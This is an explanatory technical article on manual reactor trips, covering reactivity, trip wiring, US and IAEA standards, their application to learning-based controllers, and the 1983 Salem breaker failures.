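# Manual shutdown of nuclear reactors independently of automatic and autonomous control

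## How a reactor is controlled, tripped and kept shut down

A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting heavy atoms, usually uranium-235, in a chain reaction. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, some of which cause further fissions. The control system holds or changes power in normal operation. The protection system detects dangerous conditions and trips the reactor. A trip, also called a scram, is a rapid shutdown of the chain reaction, usually by dropping or driving all the control rods into the core. An operator can also trip the reactor manually, with a switch or button, and safety standards require a manual trip that works without the control system.

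That independence matters more when a machine selects the rod movements, because no person has approved each one beforehand. Whether a particular button is independent depends partly on physics (how much a trip must do, and how fast) and partly on how the button is wired.

### Reactivity and delayed neutrons

The multiplication factor K is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Reactivity, written ρ, measures how far the chain reaction is from steady state:

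ρ = (K − 1) / K

When reactivity (ρ) is zero, the reactor is critical and its power is steady. Power grows when ρ is positive and falls when it is negative. Engineers often express reactivity in pcm, with 1,000 pcm equal to 0.01. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons strongly, so pulling a rod out adds reactivity and pushing it in reduces it. Pressurized-water reactors, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, also have boron dissolved in the coolant to absorb neutrons, but operators can change its concentration only slowly.

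Most fission neutrons appear almost at once. These prompt neutrons take about a ten-thousandth of a second to slow down and cause another fission, which is too fast for human or machine control. A small fraction, β, is delayed because certain fission fragments (precursors) must decay before they release a neutron. The MIT lecture notes *Reactor Operation Without Feedback Effects* put β at 0.0065 for a typical light-water reactor and the average delay at 12.2 seconds. Averaged over prompt and delayed neutrons, the neutron lifetime is 0.079 seconds. If power grew by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each neutron lifetime, it would rise 22,026-fold in a millisecond with the prompt lifetime, but by 1.3% with the average lifetime.

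Reactivity therefore has to stay well below β in ordinary operation. At ρ = β the reactor is critical on prompt neutrons alone, and delayed neutrons no longer limit how fast its power can rise. The value of β varies with the design. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinetics* lists typical values of 0.0075 for light-water reactors, 0.006 for the Canadian heavy-water design CANDU and 0.0035 for fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down.

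The point-kinetics equations describe all this with the core treated as a single point, so that power n depends only on time:

dn/dt = [(ρ − β) / l\*] n + Σ λᵢCᵢ

dCᵢ/dt = (βᵢ / l\*) n − λᵢCᵢ

Here l\* is the prompt neutron lifetime, Cᵢ the concentration of the i-th group of precursors, λᵢ its decay constant and βᵢ its share of β. In the first equation, the bracketed term is the gain or loss of prompt neutrons, and the sum is the supply of delayed ones. In the second, precursors form in proportion to power and disappear by decay. MIT considers the approximation acceptable for training and routine operation but often not for reactor design or some safety studies.

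Ordinary rod movement changes reactivity slowly, so power can keep rising after the rods start to go in. In one of MIT's examples, a reactor has a reactivity of 0.1β when its operators start driving the rods in, removing 0.005β each second. Power rises for another ten seconds because the delayed-neutron precursors have not yet caught up with the current power level. A trip has to remove far more reactivity, and do it much faster.

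### One trip, worked through

Take a reactor running steadily at full power n₀, with β = 0.0065, and suppose that the rods insert a reactivity of −0.05 all at once. K falls to about 0.952. Before the trip ρ was zero and n was constant, so by the first equation the delayed supply Σ λᵢCᵢ equalled βn₀/l\*. The precursors do not vanish when the rods arrive, and for a moment that supply stays where it was. The prompt population settles to match it within a few milliseconds. Setting dn/dt to zero then gives

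n / n₀ = β / (β − ρ) = 0.0065 / 0.0565 ≈ 0.115

Fission power has dropped to 11.5% of its earlier level. A weaker insertion leaves more power. With the values used in an MIT OpenCourseWare demonstration (ρ = −0.012 and β = 0.006), a third remains. The rods also take time to travel, and this limits how quickly power can drop. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, gives "a handful of seconds" for full insertion in a boiling-water reactor, where the core boils the water that drives the turbine.

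From then on the remaining precursors set the pace. The longest-lived group outlasts the others, and power ends up falling by a factor of e about every 80 seconds, the figure that DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a US Department of Energy handbook, gives for most reactors. Heavy-water reactors are an exception. Gamma rays from fission products knock extra neutrons out of the deuterium in their water, and the decline is slower. For the worked case,

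n / n₀ ≈ 0.115 e^(−t/80), with t in seconds,

which comes to 5.4% after one minute and 0.27% after five. These figures are ceilings. Shorter-lived precursors supply most of the delayed neutrons and run out first, so the early decline is a good deal steeper than the formula. That may also explain a discrepancy in the training literature. Nuclear Power Training's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* puts the initial drop at about two decades, a factor of a hundred. The step formula would need a reactivity of about −0.64 for that, which is more than twelve times the worked value; the larger figure makes sense if it takes in the first minute or so as well.

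*Lecture 19 notes*, from a course at Brigham Young University, includes an exercise on how long power takes after a trip to fall to one ten-thousandth of its earlier level, on an 80-second period. The answer is about twelve minutes if the decay starts from full power, and about nine and a half minutes if it starts from 11.5%.

### Decay heat, and reactivity that comes back

The rods stop the chain reaction, but fission products that have already formed keep decaying and giving off heat. According to ISO (2022), the international standards body, this decay heat is less than about 7% of the total during operation, so a trip removes only the other 93% or so. For a reactor that was running at 1,000 MW, Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives 70 MW immediately after shutdown, falling to about 2% of the former power within the first hour and 1% within the first day. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer,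 gives 6–7% at first and less than 1% within a day. Nuclear Power Training's *Reactor Operation* gives somewhat lower figures of 5–6% at first and roughly 1% after an hour. Some variation is expected because decay heat depends on how long the reactor had run and at what power.

In the worked trip, a 1,000 MW reactor still makes about 115 MW from fission and 60 to 70 MW from decay just after the rods go in. Five minutes later, fission contributes less than 3 MW, but decay heat is still in the tens of megawatts. The plant therefore still needs cooling after a manual trip, however well the trip button is separated from the controller.

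The reactor must also stay shut down. Hot uranium fuel captures more neutrons without fission than cool fuel does, so a core gains reactivity as its power falls. In an example from the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training text, the change in fuel temperature between zero and full power is worth 1,025 pcm near the end of a fuel cycle, so about 0.01 of the −0.05 in the worked trip would soon be lost. Cooler water usually adds more reactivity. Boron cannot go in fast enough to offset these gains, so the rods must do so. Operators must therefore keep the rods above a minimum height while the reactor runs, and this minimum rises with power, because a rod that is already most of the way in can reduce reactivity only a little further.

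Xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly, peaks in concentration eight or nine hours after shutdown and helps to keep the reactor subcritical. After about three days it has almost gone, so a core that was deeply subcritical on the first night is less so by the third day. The amount by which the core stays below criticality after a trip is called the shutdown margin, and engineers usually calculate it with the most effective rod stuck out. Operators can monitor the margin indirectly through the neutron count, because a rising count is a sign that reactivity is returning. Every core contains some source neutrons that do not come from the chain reaction, and in a subcritical core the total population levels off at S/(1 − K), where S is the number of source neutrons in each generation. At K = 0.952 that is about 21 times S, and at K = 0.99 it is 100 times S.

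### From sensor to rod

The protection chapter of NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes the trip chain in plants that Westinghouse designed. Four sensors measure the pressure in the pressurizer, the vessel that sets the coolant pressure. Each feeds a bistable, an electronic switch with an adjustable setpoint. When a channel reads more than 2,385 pounds per square inch, its bistable's output goes to zero and a relay opens one contact in each of two logic trains, A and B. The logic acts only when at least two of the four channels have tripped. It then interrupts the current to the undervoltage coil that holds a trip breaker closed, and the breaker opens.

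Each train has its own breaker. The two breakers are in series between the motor-generator sets that power the rod drives and the cabinets the control system uses to move the rods. Opening either breaker cuts the power to every drive, and the rods, 40 to 60 assemblies according to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, fall into the core. While a breaker is open, no command from the control system can hold or lift a rod, because the drives have no current.

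In boiling-water reactors, water pressure drives the control rods in, and valves take the place of the breakers. The water pushes on one side of a piston and leaves from the other. The voting also differs, with Lochbaum describing two trip channels that have two sensors each. One tripped sensor trips its channel, and the reactor trips only when both channels have tripped. Two tripped sensors are therefore enough only if they are in different channels, while three are always enough. In any design, the last component that carries out the trip, whether a breaker, a valve or the rod mechanism itself, is called the final actuation device.

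The protection system seldom fails, but the risk of core damage would be far higher without it. The NRC reports that failures of the system contribute 6.3% of the core-damage risk at the Surry plant and 1.3% at Sequoyah. The risk achievement factors, which compare the risk with the system out of action to the ordinary risk, are 1,300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah.

### Where a button can join the chain

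A manual trip button can be wired as an input to the protection logic, as some control-board switches are in Westinghouse's solid-state protection system. Such a button bypasses only the sensors. It helps when operators notice a danger that the sensors have missed, but it works only if the logic, output circuits, breakers and rods all work. If the logic is software, the software must also run correctly.

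A manual trip signal that enters after the automatic logic does not depend on that logic. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two advanced boiling-water reactors in Texas, lists four divisions of sensor channels, trip logic and trip actuators, plus two divisions of manual trip controls with their own circuitry. A fault in the automatic voting need not disable such controls, but they still depend on any output circuits and actuators they share with the automatic trip.

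The third possibility is to wire the button to the breaker. Rosa's *Independent Verification of the Operability of Reactor Trip Breaker Shunt and Under-Voltage*, a 1982 evaluation from the NRC's instrumentation branch, describes the Westinghouse version. Contacts on the manual switch directly cut power to the undervoltage coil, which opens the breaker. Other contacts on the same switch send power to the shunt coil, which also opens it. This path bypasses the sensors, bistables and voting logic, so the operator relies on the switch, its cables and the breaker's own mechanism. Each of the two manual switches actuates both trains, so technicians cannot test either one at power without tripping the reactor.

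Moving the button closer to the rods reduces the number of things that can defeat it but never eliminates them all, because none of these positions helps if the rods cannot move.

### Fail-safe design, redundancy, independence and diversity

The undervoltage coil is fail-safe (de-energize-to-trip). If it loses power, by command or by accident, the breaker opens and the rods drop. The shunt coil needs current to open the breaker, so it cannot work if its battery is dead.

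In 1982, when the automatic trip in Westinghouse plants used only the undervoltage coil, the NRC's staff wanted separate tests of both coils every 18 months. Westinghouse refused. Its safety analyses took no credit for the shunt coil, which was a standard part of the commercial breaker, and the company argued that the tests would burden utilities and might degrade a reliable system. Rosa replied that a second coil working in a different way protected against a flaw in the first, and that nobody could call it reliable without testing it. Both sides had a point, because the shunt coil is more vulnerable than the undervoltage coil to a power loss but less vulnerable to a fault in the undervoltage mechanism. It is sensible to have both, but the backup gives weak protection if it is not tested. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* shows that later Westinghouse systems also energize the shunt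 coil on automatic trips.

Redundancy means providing more parts than the job needs, such as two breakers where one would do. It protects against random failures but gives little protection against common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail from one shared cause. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, both trip breakers failed to open on an automatic signal. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the undervoltage devices.

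The usual remedy is diversity, which means using different equipment, software or physical principles for the same job. For example, if the rods withdraw when they should not, a Westinghouse plant can trip on the temperature rise across the core or on high pressure in the pressurizer, and a mistake in measuring one need not affect the other. NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1997) calls for at least one such pair of different measurements for each accident in the safety analysis. It also calls for a specific study of diversity when the protection system is digital, since identical software in four redundant divisions can contain the same error in all four. The AP1000, a later Westinghouse design described in NRC's *Instrumentation and Control Systems*, has a diverse actuation system, a backup that can trip the reactor using different technology from the main protection system.

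Independence means that a fault in one system cannot stop another from working. Designers achieve it through electrical, physical and data separation. The four Westinghouse channels, for example, have separate cable trays, equipment racks and power supplies. Control and protection are not completely separate, because the control system takes some of its readings from the protection system's sensors. These signals pass through isolation amplifiers, which stop a short circuit or stray voltage on the control side from reaching the protection side, and no signals go back to the protection system.

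If the control and protection systems share a sensor, a false reading may lead the controller to disturb the plant and also disable one of the protection channels that should respond. Under the NRC manual, if a failed protection instrument causes a disturbance that requires a trip, the protection system must still be able to trip the reactor after one further, independent failure. An autonomous controller that reads the same sensors has the same problem, however intelligent it is.

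### Automatic, autonomous and learning-based control

Much reactor control is already automatic, meaning that a controller carries out fixed steps that engineers set in advance. In a Westinghouse plant, the controller can move the rods so that coolant temperature follows a set programme as the turbine load changes. The protection system is automatic in the same sense but has far fewer actions it can take.

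Under autonomous control, a machine chooses actions without a person approving each one. A learning-based controller is one whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data or simulation, for example by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself toward those that score higher. An autonomous controller need not be learning-based and may use only hand-written rules. A learned program is not autonomous if it only recommends rod movements to an operator.

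Whether a controller's rules are hand-written or learned affects the trip chain indirectly. An analyst can read hand-written rules and work out which commands they allow. This is much harder with a learned controller, so it is more prudent to assume that it might command any rod movement the drives can physically make. The protection channels respond to the rise in temperature and pressure from an unwanted rod withdrawal, whether a broken relay or a learned policy caused it. However, they will respond in time only if the withdrawal is no faster, and its pattern no more unusual, than those the designers analysed.

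## The standards that require a manual trip, and their reasons

Reactor standards require plants to give operators a means of ordering a trip, keep the trip equipment independent of the control system, and provide diversity. These requirements are easy to confuse, but a plant can meet one without the others. For example, a trip button that feeds the same software as the automatic trip can be independent of the controller without being diverse. In US law, the three requirements are spread across several texts.

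### The General Design Criteria

In 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated US reactors before the NRC, added the General Design Criteria to its licensing rules through a notice titled *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. Criteria 20 to 29 cover protection and reactivity control. None of these ten criteria requires a manual trip in the June 2026 text of *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules.

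Criterion 20 requires an automatic protection system. It must start the reactivity control systems, and any others needed, to keep the fuel within its design limits during disturbances expected at least once in the plant's life, such as a turbine trip. It must also detect accidents and start the safety equipment for them. Under Criterion 21, no single failure may cause the loss of protection, and technicians must be able to test the system while the reactor runs. Criterion 23, the fail-safe rule, requires the system to enter a safe state, or one that the designer has shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or its connections or is exposed to fire, steam or radiation.

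Criterion 22 requires that the effects of earthquakes, maintenance, testing and accident conditions on redundant channels not cause loss of the protection function, and that designers use diverse functions or components "to the extent practical" to prevent that loss. The qualifier leaves the applicant and the reviewer to judge how much diversity is enough. The later rule on anticipated transients without scram (ATWS), which NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (1997) reproduces, instead prescribes specific diverse equipment.

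Criterion 24 requires the protection system to be independent of the control system. If any one component or channel of the control system is lost, or any one protection channel that the control system also uses, what remains must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. Suppose that a plant has three temperature channels, trips when two of them agree, and also uses one of them for control. If the shared channel fails, both of the others must work, so one more failure defeats the trip. With four channels, three remain and the trip can survive one more failure. The criterion allows connections between control and protection only if they do not significantly impair safety.

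Two further criteria cover the damage a faulty controller might do to the core. Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity control systems, such as an accidental rod withdrawal. Criterion 28 limits how much reactivity those systems can add in an accident, and how fast, so that even in the worst case the coolant boundary suffers no more than slight local yielding and the core can still be cooled.

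Criterion 26 requires two independent reactivity control systems of different design principles. One must use control rods, preferably with a positive means of inserting them, and must allow for stuck rods. The other must be able to handle the reactivity changes that come with planned power changes, including those caused by xenon. One of the two must be able to hold the core subcritical when cold. In a pressurized-water reactor, boron in the coolant usually fills the second role, which gives the plant a second way to stay shut down but not a second fast trip. Criterion 27 requires the systems together, with the neutron absorber that the emergency cooling system injects and a margin for stuck rods, to keep the core coolable after an accident. Criterion 29 requires an "extremely high probability" that protection and reactivity control systems will work in expected disturbances, but does not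 quantify it.

The AEC knew that the list of criteria was incomplete. The introduction, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (checked in August 2026), lists several matters for later work. One is the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements", now called common-cause failure, for which it cites Criteria 22, 24, 26 and 29. Applicants still have to consider such failures, but after half a century the criteria do not explain how.

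Criterion 19 requires a control room from which operators can run the plant safely and keep it safe in an accident. It also requires equipment outside the control room that can bring the reactor promptly to hot shutdown. These requirements come close to requiring a manual trip, but they don't specify how the operators' command reaches the rods.

### The clauses on manual initiation

Two Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standards explicitly require a manual trip, and they have the force of law because the NRC incorporates them in its regulations. The older, IEEE 279, dates from 1971. As AEC (1973) summarized it, clause 4.17 requires that operators be able to start each protective action by hand at the level of the whole system, that no single failure prevent the action, and that manual initiation depend on a minimum of equipment. Protective actions include tripping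 the reactor and sealing the containment building.

IEEE 603, first adopted in its 1991 edition, replaced IEEE 279 and covers a wider range of safety systems. NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft guide, divides clause 6.2 of IEEE 603 into three duties. Operators in the control room must be able to start every automatic protective action by hand in each division. They must also have controls for any protective action the designers chose not to automate, and for keeping the plant safe once the protective actions are complete. The designer must minimize the number of separate movements an operator has to make and the amount of equipment that has to work.

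A division is a set of equipment that is physically, electrically and functionally independent of the other redundant sets. Many modern plants have four divisions. Clause 7.2 requires that manual control of the breakers, valves and motors that carry out a protective action not defeat the single-failure requirement or clause 6.2, as NRC (2012) notes in its guidance for reviewers. An override switch that let an operator hold a trip breaker closed would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

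Neither manual-initiation clause requires the operator's signal to bypass the automatic logic. The requirement for a minimum of equipment limits the number of parts between the button and the rods, but not how many of those parts the automatic trip may also use. The dispute over Regulatory Guide 1.62 centered on that difference.

### Regulatory Guide 1.62 in 1973

A regulatory guide describes one way of complying that the regulator's staff will accept. It is not binding, but an applicant who chooses another way has to justify it. The AEC published Regulatory Guide 1.62 in October 1973 to explain clause 4.17. The guide sets out six positions in little more than a page.

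Some in the industry had argued that individual switches for each pump, valve and rod would satisfy the clause, since this would need the least equipment. The AEC rejected the argument because a protective action can involve starting auxiliary systems and positioning valves, all in the right order, and an operator working through a row of switches may miss a step. The guide therefore calls for system-level initiation, where one command does everything the automatic signal would have done. The system-level switches should be in the control room, within easy reach.

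The guide recommends that the manual and automatic paths share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the final actuation devices and the equipment they operate. The Westinghouse arrangement, in which the manual switch acts directly on the coils of the trip breaker, fits this advice well. The AEC made one exception, allowing the two paths to share the circuits that put actions in order if the control room also had individual controls for the components. No single failure in the manual, automatic or shared parts should prevent operators or the automatic system from starting the action.

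Once started, the action should run to completion. An operator who lets go of the button too early, or a signal that flickers, must not leave the rods halfway in. The NRC's 2008 draft allows interlocks that protect equipment to interrupt a sequence. It also allows operators to step in deliberately when a procedure directs them to, such as after verifying that a safety system started for no reason.

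### What changed in 2010, and why

By 2008 many plants were replacing analogue protection equipment with computers, and the 1973 guide had nothing specific on software. The NRC's draft revision kept the advice on shared equipment and made it stricter. In a digital plant, the manual controls should connect downstream of the digital safety system's outputs, so that the operator's signal never passes through the software.

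The staff revised that text after public comment and presented the new version in December 2009 to a panel of the independent committee that advises the NRC. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009) is the transcript of that meeting. Companies had objected that the draft mixed the manual initiation that IEEE 603 requires, which must use safety-grade equipment, with the diverse backup that NRC policy on digital common-cause failure calls for, which does not have to. The staff agreed that the two needed to be separated but rejected the further argument that a guide to IEEE 603 should leave out diversity altogether.

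Terry Jackson of the NRC staff told the panel that the question had arisen because designers of new reactors were sending the manual signal through the same equipment as the automatic one. The staff had looked for the reason behind the 1973 advice against this but found none in writing. Its best guess was that the AEC had wanted some diversity in analogue plants, and the staff thought it could drop the advice because a separate policy now covered diversity. Charles Brown, who chaired the panel, was reluctant to lose it. He compared a manual trip downstream of the logic to a switch placed directly in the power lines to the rod mechanisms: "It's very effective. Shuts the plant down."

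NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Open Session* (2010) lists the changes that the staff then took to the full committee. Positions 1 to 3 now referred to divisions instead of systems, and Position 3 included new requirements for displays. Position 4 no longer included the advice on minimum shared equipment. Position 5, on using a minimum of equipment overall, did not change. A new Position 7 contained the guidance on diversity, which placed the connection downstream of the digital outputs, and a new Position 8 allowed one safety-grade manual control to satisfy both sets of criteria. The NRC issued the revision in June 2010, according to its *Final Regulatory Guide* (2010).

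A plant under the revised guide may therefore have two manual trips. IEEE 603 requires one, which must be safety-grade but may use the protection software. The other, the diverse trip, must not use that software, but it may be of lower grade. William Kemper of the staff confirmed that it could run on another microprocessor, as long as this differed from the main system. If the plant's designers keep the two trips separate, the one that still works after a software failure may be the lower-grade one. Position 8 avoids this problem. It is optional, but it looks like the better choice for a reactor whose operators may need to overrule a machine.

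The change from systems to divisions also had a drawback. Brown pointed out that a single switch for all four divisions could be a single point of failure. Separate switches avoid this but require more operator movements, which conflicts with the aim of keeping them few. Khoi Nguyen, who presented the guide, replied that IEEE 603 had already required initiation by division for years. A designer can meet both aims with two switches that each trip every division, as Westinghouse did.

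Another panel member, John Sieber, was more worried about what the operator sees. Trip coils are easy to wire to a switch, but the operator also needs an instrument to show whether the trip worked, which may depend on the software that has failed. Brown added that an older control room might have had 20 or 30 separate indications, while a digital plant may process them all in four divisions with identical software. The staff answered that reviewers examine the whole path from sensor to final actuation device, and that the displays must not be subject to the same common-cause failure. Sieber still thought that a designer "with a crafty mind" could follow the guide and build a poor system.

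### The international requirements and a second national regime

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes requirements that countries may adopt in their own law. Its design standard for nuclear plants, SSR-2/1 (current revision 2016), has a similar order of priorities to the US criteria. The protection system must start safety actions automatically and be able to override unsafe actions of the control system. Designers must prevent interference between protection and control by separating them, avoiding interconnections or making them functionally independent. The standard goes further than Criterion 26 by requiring at least two diverse and independent systems for shutting the reactor down. It leaves the details of manual initiation mainly to a guide, SSG-39, which recommends that operators have the means to start safety actions by hand. The NRC staff's *Guidance for the Power,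 Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) describes SSG-39 as generally consistent with the principles of the IEEE standards but does not accept it as a way of complying with US rules.

The United Kingdom relies more on principles than on prescribed clauses. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation expects automatic initiation for faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. It also expects designs to let staff start a safety function but not cancel one that has started correctly. The American texts reach much the same result through the single-failure rule and clause 7.2, but the British principle is easier to apply to a new kind of controller because it directly specifies what staff can and cannot do.

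| Text | Manual trip | Independence from control | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Design Criteria 20–29 | Not required | Criterion 24 | Criterion 22, to the extent practical; Criterion 26 for reactivity control |
| IEEE 279 (1971) | Clause 4.17 | Clause 4.7 | Not in clause 4.17 |
| IEEE 603 (1991) | Clause 6.2 | Clause 5.6 | Not in clause 6.2 |
| Regulatory Guide 1.62 (1973) | Recommended method | Outside its subject | Indirectly, through little shared equipment |
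| Regulatory Guide 1.62 (2010) | Recommended method | Outside its subject | Position 7 |
| IAEA SSR-2/1 | Mainly left to SSG-39 | Required | Two diverse shutdown systems |

### Which editions apply in 2026

Which standard a US plant must meet depends on its age. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) sets out the rule as it stood in December 2025. Plants with construction permits issued before 1971 may follow either their original licensing basis or IEEE 603-1991. Those with permits issued between January 1971 and May 1999 may follow either IEEE 279 or IEEE 603-1991. Anyone who has applied since 13 May 1999 must meet IEEE 603-1991. IEEE withdrew the 1971 edition of IEEE 279 long ago, but the NRC kept it in the rules so that owners would not have to rebuild plants designed to meet it.

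In the same notice, the NRC proposed to add the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 and took comments until February 2026. The main new clause in that edition is 5.16, on common-cause failure. The NRC would make only the clause's first sentence binding. That sentence requires designers to address such failures where they could degrade or defeat a safety function. This proposal is separate from the wider revision of NRC rules that the president ordered in May 2025, and from Parts 53 and 57, which concern newer kinds of reactor.

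The staff also recognizes that some advanced designs with strong passive safety features may justify alternatives to parts of IEEE 603-2018. A designer could use this to argue for a different kind of manual trip. The argument would have to rest on the reactor's physics, because the quality of the controller does not affect whether the trip will work if the controller fails.

### Why require a manual trip at all

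The standards contain few reasons for their clauses. For example, the staff searched for the basis of the 1973 advice and did not find it. Three arguments are still fairly clear from what the clauses require.

Designers choose what the protection system measures and the setpoints at which it trips, based on the events they have foreseen. An operator has other sources of information, such as a phone call about a fire, a strange noise or a rod pattern that makes no sense. A manual trip lets the operator act on this information before any measured quantity reaches its setpoint, or even if none ever would. This argument is strongest when the plant or its controller is new, because the list of foreseen events is then least complete.

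The automatic system can also fail when a measured quantity does reach its setpoint. How much a manual trip helps then depends on what the two paths share. Let s be the probability that a shared part fails when a trip is needed, a the probability that the rest of the automatic path fails, and m the probability that the rest of the manual path fails, including the person. If these failures are independent of one another, the probability that neither path trips the reactor is

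P = s + (1 − s) × a × m

Suppose, for illustration, that the automatic trip fails once in 10,000 demands and that the operator and the manual circuit together fail once in ten. If the paths share nothing, s is zero and P is 1 in 100,000, so even a manual trip this unreliable makes a failure to shut down ten times less likely. If half of the automatic failures arise in shared equipment, s and a are each 0.00005 and P is 0.000055, which is less than a twofold improvement. If all of them arise in shared equipment, the manual trip adds nothing. This is the practical case for the AEC's old advice, though it may not have been the AEC's own reasoning. Better operator training cannot make up for a large s, because m does not affect the first term of the formula.

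The remaining argument concerns responsibility. Criterion 19 and clause 6.2 both rely on people in the control room to keep the plant safe during an accident and after the automatic actions have finished. It would be unreasonable to hold them responsible for a reactor if the equipment they were supposed to supervise could prevent them from stopping it. Unlike the other two arguments, this one does not depend on people detecting danger better than machines. It does not by itself show that a manual trip reduces risk, so it supports having the button more than it supports any particular wiring.

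### The case against relying on people

The NRC's 2008 draft gives 30 minutes as the normal time for operators to analyse a problem and respond to it, unless a designer can justify less. The rods need only seconds to insert, but a fast rise in reactivity can damage fuel long before anyone has read a display. For such events, m in the formula is close to one, and the manual trip adds almost no protection.

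People may also misread an instrument, distrust a correct one or wait for confirmation that arrives too late. The clauses on unambiguous displays, accessible switches and few movements are meant to reduce m, but they cannot bring it down to the level of good automatic equipment.

Each additional way to trip a reactor can also trip it by mistake, and the false-trip rates of the manual and automatic paths roughly add together. A needless trip stops electricity production and suddenly changes the plant's temperature and pressure. The rule that an action runs to completion makes a mistaken press more serious, since the operator cannot simply cancel it.

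The standards require a manual trip in addition to the automatic one, so these objections are not decisive. Criterion 20 requires automatic initiation, IEEE 603 adds manual initiation of the same actions, and the single-failure rule prohibits any single fault in the manual equipment from disabling the automatic trip. Either the protection system or the operator can trip the reactor, so an operator who is slow or mistakenly fails to press the button leaves the plant no worse off than it would be without a manual trip. Operators may still trip the reactor needlessly, but regulators accept this because the alternative may be damage to the core.

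The standards do rely on people in some cases. IEEE 603 allows designers to leave some protective actions entirely to operators if analysis shows that there is enough time. Jackson gave the example of a burst tube in a steam generator, after which operators at many plants isolate the damaged generator by hand. The objections about slowness and error apply fully to such actions.

### How the texts apply to learning-based control

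Most of these texts predate learning-based control of reactors, and their clauses on manual initiation make no special provision for it. Their general separation requirements still apply to it. Criterion 24 covers the failure of any control component, including a learned controller. An older NRC review plan directs reviewers to confirm that the accident analysis takes no credit for control systems. They must also confirm that failures of those systems would neither significantly impair the protection system nor create conditions more severe than the safety systems can handle. A developer can therefore meet these requirements without the difficult task of proving that a learned controller behaves well.

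It is harder to show that the controller cannot create conditions beyond the design of the safety systems. Criterion 25 refers to a "single malfunction" and gives accidental rod withdrawal as an example. A learned controller with a flaw might move several groups of rods in an unusual order, and it is not obvious whether this is one malfunction or many. The definitions in the General Design Criteria favour the stricter answer, that it is one, because they count multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence as a single failure. All the commands that follow from one flaw would then count as one malfunction, which supports the cautious assumption that the controller may order any movement the drives can make.

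The separation between control and protection must also cover data communication. In its 2025 draft guidance, the NRC warns that faults can spread through communication links even when equipment is physically and electrically separate. It mentions a one-way hardware data link as an acceptable way to keep unauthorized users out of safety systems. A learned controller could then read the protection system's measurements but not send anything back.

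Under the same guidance, a safety system must be "predictable and repeatable", so that a given set of inputs always produces the same outputs. A program that keeps learning during operation would not meet this requirement, so it would be difficult to use in the protection system. A neural network whose training has ended could meet it, because its response to a given input no longer changes, although that response might be consistently wrong. The requirement applies only to safety systems, so a developer could use either kind of program in the control system, provided that the trip works without it.

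## Salem, 1983: operators trip a reactor after the automatic trip fails

In February 1983, the operators of Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor in New Jersey, had to trip it by hand twice, three days apart. Both times, the protection system had already sent a trip signal, but both trip breakers had stayed closed. Shutting down the reactor then depended on the operators and on how much equipment the manual trip shared with the automatic trip.

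### The two trips

On 22 February the reactor was at 20% power during a routine startup. As operators transferred the plant's electrical load from off-site to on-site power, one of its 4,000-volt distribution buses failed, disabling the feedwater controls. Water levels in the steam generators fell quickly. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the NRC staff's report on whether the plant could run again, states that the low-level signal that should have tripped the reactor came about 20 seconds after the bus failed.

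The operators had spent those seconds assessing the plant, and they decided on a manual trip at about the moment the signal arrived. The operator at the switch accidentally pulled off its J-shaped handle and had to refit it. According to the utility's own *Licensee Event Report* (Frahm, 1983), the manual trip still came only about 3 seconds after the breakers failed. The pressurizer had also lost the water spray that limits its pressure, and two relief valves opened, but the coolant system was not damaged.

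The second failure came at 12:21 a.m. on 25 February (What is Nuclear, *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*). The reactor was starting up again, at 12% power, with the operators controlling the feedwater by hand. The water level reached the same setpoint, and again neither breaker opened. This time the operators began to assess the plant only when the alarm came. They tripped the reactor 25 seconds later and had it in cold shutdown by 2:54 a.m. the next day, according to a second *Licensee Event Report* (Frahm, 1983). NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), which warned other plants within hours, gives the delay as about 30 seconds.

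The operators recognized that the protection system had failed only about half an hour later, after checking the instruments and confirming that the setpoints were correct. Dircks concludes from interviews that they had pressed the switch because of what they saw in the plant, without knowing that an automatic trip should already have occurred. The manual trip therefore did not depend on diagnosing the failure, which would have taken far too long.

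The operators' training partly explains the 25-second delay. They did not routinely act on the panel that showed which trip signal came first, because they had seen faults on it and on neighbouring panels. Some could not say whether a red light on the protection display meant that the system had sent a trip signal or that the breakers had opened. Under their procedure, they were also to trip the reactor by hand if power stayed high or the rods failed to insert, and checking for those conditions takes longer than looking for a trip signal.

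### How the first failure went unnoticed

On 22 February the rods had dropped within seconds of the signal, and reviewers focused on why the operators had tripped the reactor. The operators had cleared the first-signal panel without noting what it showed. The plant had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip, and its reviewers were not used to interpreting the times on the computer's event printout. Even the NRC's bulletin of 25 February left open whether the first trip had been manual or automatic.

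NRC inspectors arrived on 26 February and asked about the earlier trip. The utility then studied the printout more closely and saw that the breakers had also failed on 22 February. It had restarted the reactor with an automatic trip that did not work. The NRC fined the utility $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

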